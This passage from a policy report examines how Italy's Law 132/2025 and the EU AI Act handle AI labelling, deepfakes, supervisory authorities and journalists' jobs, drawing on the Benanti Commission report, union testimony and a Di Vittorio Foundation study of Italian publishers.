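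The upload declaration also filled a gap in the AI Act. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun is not a deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. But the DSA already lists deepfake markings and a tool for users to declare them among the ways the largest platforms can reduce risk, so the Italian rule would have mattered mainly for smaller video platforms.

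Viewers of broadcast news lost little without Article 23, which would have added a mention of AI to Italy's media code. The code already forbids techniques that manipulate information in ways viewers cannot recognize, and that wording is broad enough to cover AI. Article 4 of Law 132/2025 also prohibits AI in the media from harming pluralism or the objectivity, completeness, impartiality and fairness of information, but it does not require a label.

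### What Article 50 requires now

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking requirement does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's material.

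Deployers must disclose deepfakes to the audience, though in evidently artistic or satirical works they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A newspaper that uses a chatbot to draft a report on a council meeting can therefore publish it without an AI label, provided an editor reviews it and the publisher takes responsibility. If the newspaper publishes unchecked automated reports on council decisions, it must disclose that they were made with AI. It must also disclose that a realistic video of the mayor was made with AI, even after careful editing, because the editorial exemption covers only text.

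Under the exemption, who takes responsibility for an article matters more than how it was written. That is close to what a publisher's signature can prove. The exemption also spares newspapers the loss of trust that Altay and Gilardi measured, but readers who want to know whether AI wrote an article will often not find out.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays only part of this. The proposal gave providers until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on an earlier deadline, 2 December 2026. The delay did not cover deployers' duties to disclose deepfakes and unreviewed text.

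The European Commission has also organized work on a voluntary code of practice to show companies how to comply. The first draft, from December 2025, asked providers to combine several techniques, including attached records and hidden watermarks, because none is reliable enough alone. It proposed that deployers use a common icon based on a two-letter abbreviation, such as "AI", "KI" or "IA". A European scheme may therefore give Italian audiences a mark much like the one the Senate deleted.

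### The deepfake offence

Italy did keep a national rule against harmful deepfakes. Law 132/2025 added Article 612-quater to the criminal code, which punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices of that person without their consent. The material must be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

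An early draft of the bill, *Norme di principio in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, would have set a prison term of six months to three years for spreading such material with the aim of harming someone, even if no harm followed. The final law requires actual harm.

Barachini credited the deepfake offence to the Benanti Commission, although the 2024 report did not propose it. The offence may still deter some of the election manipulation that worried the commission. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but there are exceptions, including deepfakes of public authorities targeted because of their office. A candidate who holds no office would usually have to file a complaint, and a conviction would almost certainly come after the vote.

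## Who should supervise AI, and what protects journalists' jobs?

The Benanti Commission concluded that Italy could not carry out any of its proposals without a national authority or agency for AI, and it wanted the government to name one immediately. A year and a half later, Italy gave the task to two existing government agencies. To protect journalists' jobs, the commission proposed a principle it called "human value", with one working example and few rules.

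### One body, named early

The AI Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the rules. A market surveillance authority investigates systems already on the market and can impose penalties.

The 2024 report supports its case for early action by citing Spain, which had already created a supervisory agency, AESIA. The European Commission had also set up its AI Office before the AI Act became law, by a decision of 24 January 2024, on the understanding that it could revise the decision later.

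The Italian body would need staff with broad scientific expertise, above all in the hard sciences, so that it could understand AI and keep up with it. It would coordinate all the other national bodies whose work touches on AI. It would also have several tasks in publishing:

- promoting guidelines and codes of conduct, including for publishers that adopt generative AI
- industrial doctorates, in which doctoral students would work inside publishing companies
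- a regulatory sandbox, normally a supervised trial of new applications, in which the body would also fund pilot programmes
- continuing training for journalists, possibly leading to a certificate

Some measures could work without such a body, so the claim that nothing could is too strong. A training register would need somebody to inspect and penalize developers, but ANSA was already certifying its stories, and publishers can write model licences without a regulator. The funding role could also create a conflict of interest, because the body might pay for a newspaper's AI tool and later have to judge whether the tool was lawful.

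The commission did not decide whether an authority or an agency should supervise AI. In Italy, an independent authority such as AGCOM makes decisions separately from the government, while an agency normally works under the government's direction. The 2024 report quotes a draft recital of the AI Act under which national authorities should act "independently, impartially and without bias", but draws no conclusion from it about which kind of body to choose. Spain's agency, AESIA, comes under a ministry, so the Spanish example doesn't settle the question in favour of independence either.

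### Two government agencies

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 names AgID, the agency for digital administration, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, as Italy's AI authorities. AgID promotes AI and is the notifying authority. ACN is the market surveillance authority, which can inspect and impose penalties, and is Italy's point of contact with the EU. The two agencies run the sandboxes together. The law took effect about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming authorities, although the commission had wanted Italy to act early.

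Cost was probably one reason for this choice, since both agencies already existed and the law allows almost no new spending. The choice also suited the government because it wanted to keep political responsibility for AI in the prime minister's office, and an independent authority would have moved supervision outside it. Having two agencies partly separates promotion from supervision, although ACN also promotes AI in cybersecurity.

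The main objection is that neither agency is independent of the government. Ministries and the police use AI too, so ACN may have to investigate the government it answers to. The press also has reason to worry. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI-drafted article criticizing the prime minister and doesn't label it because an editor has reviewed it. If somebody complains, the supervisor has to find out whether the review took place, and may question the newsroom about how it works. An agency whose director the prime minister appoints and can dismiss is poorly suited to do this, even if it acts fairly.

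AGCOM, which is independent and already supervises broadcasters, asked in May 2025 for a role in supervising AI. Law 132/2025 gives it no new powers under the AI Act, and it has no seat on the committee that coordinates the two agencies. The committee's members are the agencies' directors and the head of the prime minister's department for digital transformation. The central bank and two financial regulators take part when a matter concerns them. AGCOM has a good claim to supervise AI in the media, but a much weaker one in hospitals or factories.

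Legislative Decree 179/2026 has since set out who supervises what. According to Studio Cataldi, AgID and ACN keep their roles, the financial regulators supervise high-risk AI in banking, finance and insurance, and the data protection authority covers biometrics, emotion recognition and justice. This partly answers the objection about independence, because the data protection authority is independent and Law 132/2025 had not given it this role. But AGCOM is not among the market surveillance authorities, so ACN appears to be responsible for checking newspapers' AI disclosures. The disclosure duties had already applied for almost twelve weeks when the decree took effect.

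The agencies may also lack the expertise the commission wanted. The draft decree had 51 articles, according to the data protection authority's opinion (Garante Privacy, 2026), yet in its cost report, *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the government expects the authorities to do the new work with their existing staff and money. They could hire AI specialists only by spending less on something else.

### Journalists as an asset

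In its 2024 report, the commission asked institutions and publishers to base every strategic decision on "human value" (*valore uomo*). It said publishers should count their journalists among the company's assets and therefore give them up-to-date tools to improve their work. The commission hoped that better journalism would restore readers' trust and revive the industry.

The Commission's one concrete model is a reform of the state's contracts with news agencies. To get a contract, an agency must give its journalists permanent jobs and pay them at least the minimum in the national labour contract. The contract is also worth more if the agency employs more journalists. FNSI, the journalists' union, praised this last feature at its hearing.

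In a hypothetical case, an agency could save €500,000 a year in salaries by replacing ten journalists with software. If the state contract paid €20,000 per journalist, the agency would lose €200,000 and its saving would fall to €300,000, making replacement less attractive but still profitable. The contract also does not limit the use of AI, so an agency could keep all its journalists and publish mostly machine-written copy.

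This model covers only companies that sell news to the state, and it does not help freelancers unless an agency hires them. The commission's praise for it was not independent, because the reform came from the commission's own department.

Public subsidies could extend the idea to newspapers. The 2024 report records the hope that subsidies will depend on rules for AI in newsrooms, with particular attention to jobs, but proposes none.

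### What the union, the publishers and Benanti wanted

FNSI feared for journalists who mainly compile material, a significant part of the workforce. Alongside this concern, the commission cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI affects about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. About half of these jobs may suffer, while the rest may become more productive. The estimate covers all occupations, so it gives little idea of the risk to journalists.

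The publishers' federation, FIEG, also saw opportunities. AI can adapt articles to different platforms and take over repetitive work, which leaves reporters more time for investigations. But publishers could use the time saved to employ fewer reporters instead.

FIEG told the commission that publishers had already started to regulate themselves. Evidence in the 2024 report suggests that such codes are often weak. A study of AI policies at 52 news organizations around the world found that about 69 per cent mentioned possible pitfalls, but only 8 per cent set out accountability mechanisms. The report's list of twelve countries where publishers had tried to regulate their own use of AI does not include Italy.

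Benanti warned of newsrooms without journalists when he addressed the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the public broadcaster, on 18 January 2024 (transcript in Commissione parlamentare vigilanza Rai, *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). He considered journalists essential to democracy but thought they could exist only if the publishing industry could withstand commercial competition. Publishers can use this argument too, because job protections will not help for long if the employer goes out of business. He called training the fundamental issue.

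Benanti was also concerned about who controls the news. He told the committee that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges on the road to a beach near New York so that buses could not pass. Historians dispute this story, but Benanti used it to argue that technology distributes power. An algorithm that determines which stories reach which people can take control of the editorial line away from the newsroom, so journalists could lose influence even if their publisher kept them all.

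Benanti did not want to rely on platforms to regulate themselves. He suggested a law requiring them to remove certain content quickly when an authority asks. A senator asked him how his group would work with AGCOM, but he did not answer that point. He also did not mention a national AI authority, which the commission would call indispensable two months later.

### Evidence from Italian publishers

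Early evidence only partly supports FNSI's fear. Como's *L'AI nel settore editoriale in Italia*, published by the Di Vittorio Foundation in April 2025, draws on a literature review and interviews with ten people. Eight were delegates of Slc Cgil, a communications workers' union, mostly at large groups such as RCS, GEDI and Mondadori. The other two were activists for translators and for people who adapt film dialogue for dubbing.

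The CGIL union confederation founded the Di Vittorio Foundation, and Como, who is a union official, interviewed no managers. The study is useful evidence of what union representatives saw, but it cannot measure job losses across the industry.

The delegates reported no general replacement of staff by AI. Publishers were trying it on transcription, editing, headlines and the moderation of readers' comments, with people checking the results. A delegate at RCS, which publishes *Corriere della Sera*, said that automated processes needed at least three people to make them work. *La Repubblica* used machine translation for a while but stopped because the results were recognizably machine-made. In the one clear case of replacement, the German group Axel Springer closed the Milan office of its news service Upday and dismissed its four employees. A few months later, an AI news generator took over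 under the same name.

High costs and doubts about quality made publishers cautious. A delegate at Rizzoli reasoned that AI could do little to cut printing costs, so publishers would find it worthwhile only if it reduced staff, perhaps in three or four years. The interviews are more than a year and a half old, and AI models have improved greatly since then, so the lack of job losses at the time is weak evidence about late 2026.

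Freelancers may be at greater risk than staff. A Mondadori delegate expected the company to cut spending on outside contributors first. Some publishers already ask translators to correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch. The activist for translators found this more tiring, and a 2023 study by the French translators' association ATLAS found that it saved no time. Some dubbing companies demand lower fees when they supply an AI translation, although the national contract forbids this. If the same happens in journalism, freelancers will lose income before staff lose jobs, and contracts that reward permanent employment will not protect freelancers.

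AI conditions on subsidies may also be hard to apply. One RCS delegate at Como recalled that the group had 7,500 employees in 1998 and now has fewer than half as many. Publishers were cutting staff long before generative AI, so an official would struggle to tell whether AI or falling sales had caused a particular redundancy.

### The rules since 2024

The journalists' code of ethics has gone furthest. Article 19 of the version approved in December 2024, which Como quotes, forbids replacing journalistic work with AI. Journalists must disclose their use of AI in producing or altering text, images and sound, and must check sources and facts.

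The journalists' code has a stricter labelling rule than the AI Act, so a journalist who publishes a reviewed AI draft without a label can breach the code even though the newspaper complies with EU law. But the code binds journalists, not the publishers who decide whether to replace them.

Article 42 of the journalists' national contract gives staff some say by requiring publishers to negotiate technological changes with their representatives. The clause is not specific to AI. In July 2024 the journalists' committee at *Corriere della Sera* complained that RCS had made an agreement with OpenAI without involving them. In February 2025 the online publisher ItaliaOnline and the unions signed an AI protocol, which Como cites as an example of joint monitoring.

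Article 4 of Law 132/2025 prohibits uses of AI that harm media pluralism, freedom of expression, or the fairness and completeness of information. It sets no penalty of its own and does not mention employment. A publisher could replace half its reporters with AI without breaching it, provided the coverage stayed complete and fair. A court might still use the article to interpret other rules. The law attaches no AI conditions to press subsidies.

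Some of the general provisions on work in Italy's AI law may help journalists a little. Employers must tell workers about AI in the cases covered by existing employment law, and an observatory at the labour ministry monitors which sectors AI affects most. Article 13 limits AI in the intellectual professions to supporting tasks and requires professionals to tell their clients which systems they use. This suits freelancers who sell articles to newspapers better than staff reporters, who have no clients.

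The law matches the commission's ideas most closely on training. Article 24 instructs the government to provide for AI courses run by professional orders, which would include the Order of Journalists. It also allows for professionals' pay to reflect the responsibilities and risks of using AI. The article rules out any new cost to the public budget, so the Order would probably have to pay for the courses itself or charge the journalists who take them.
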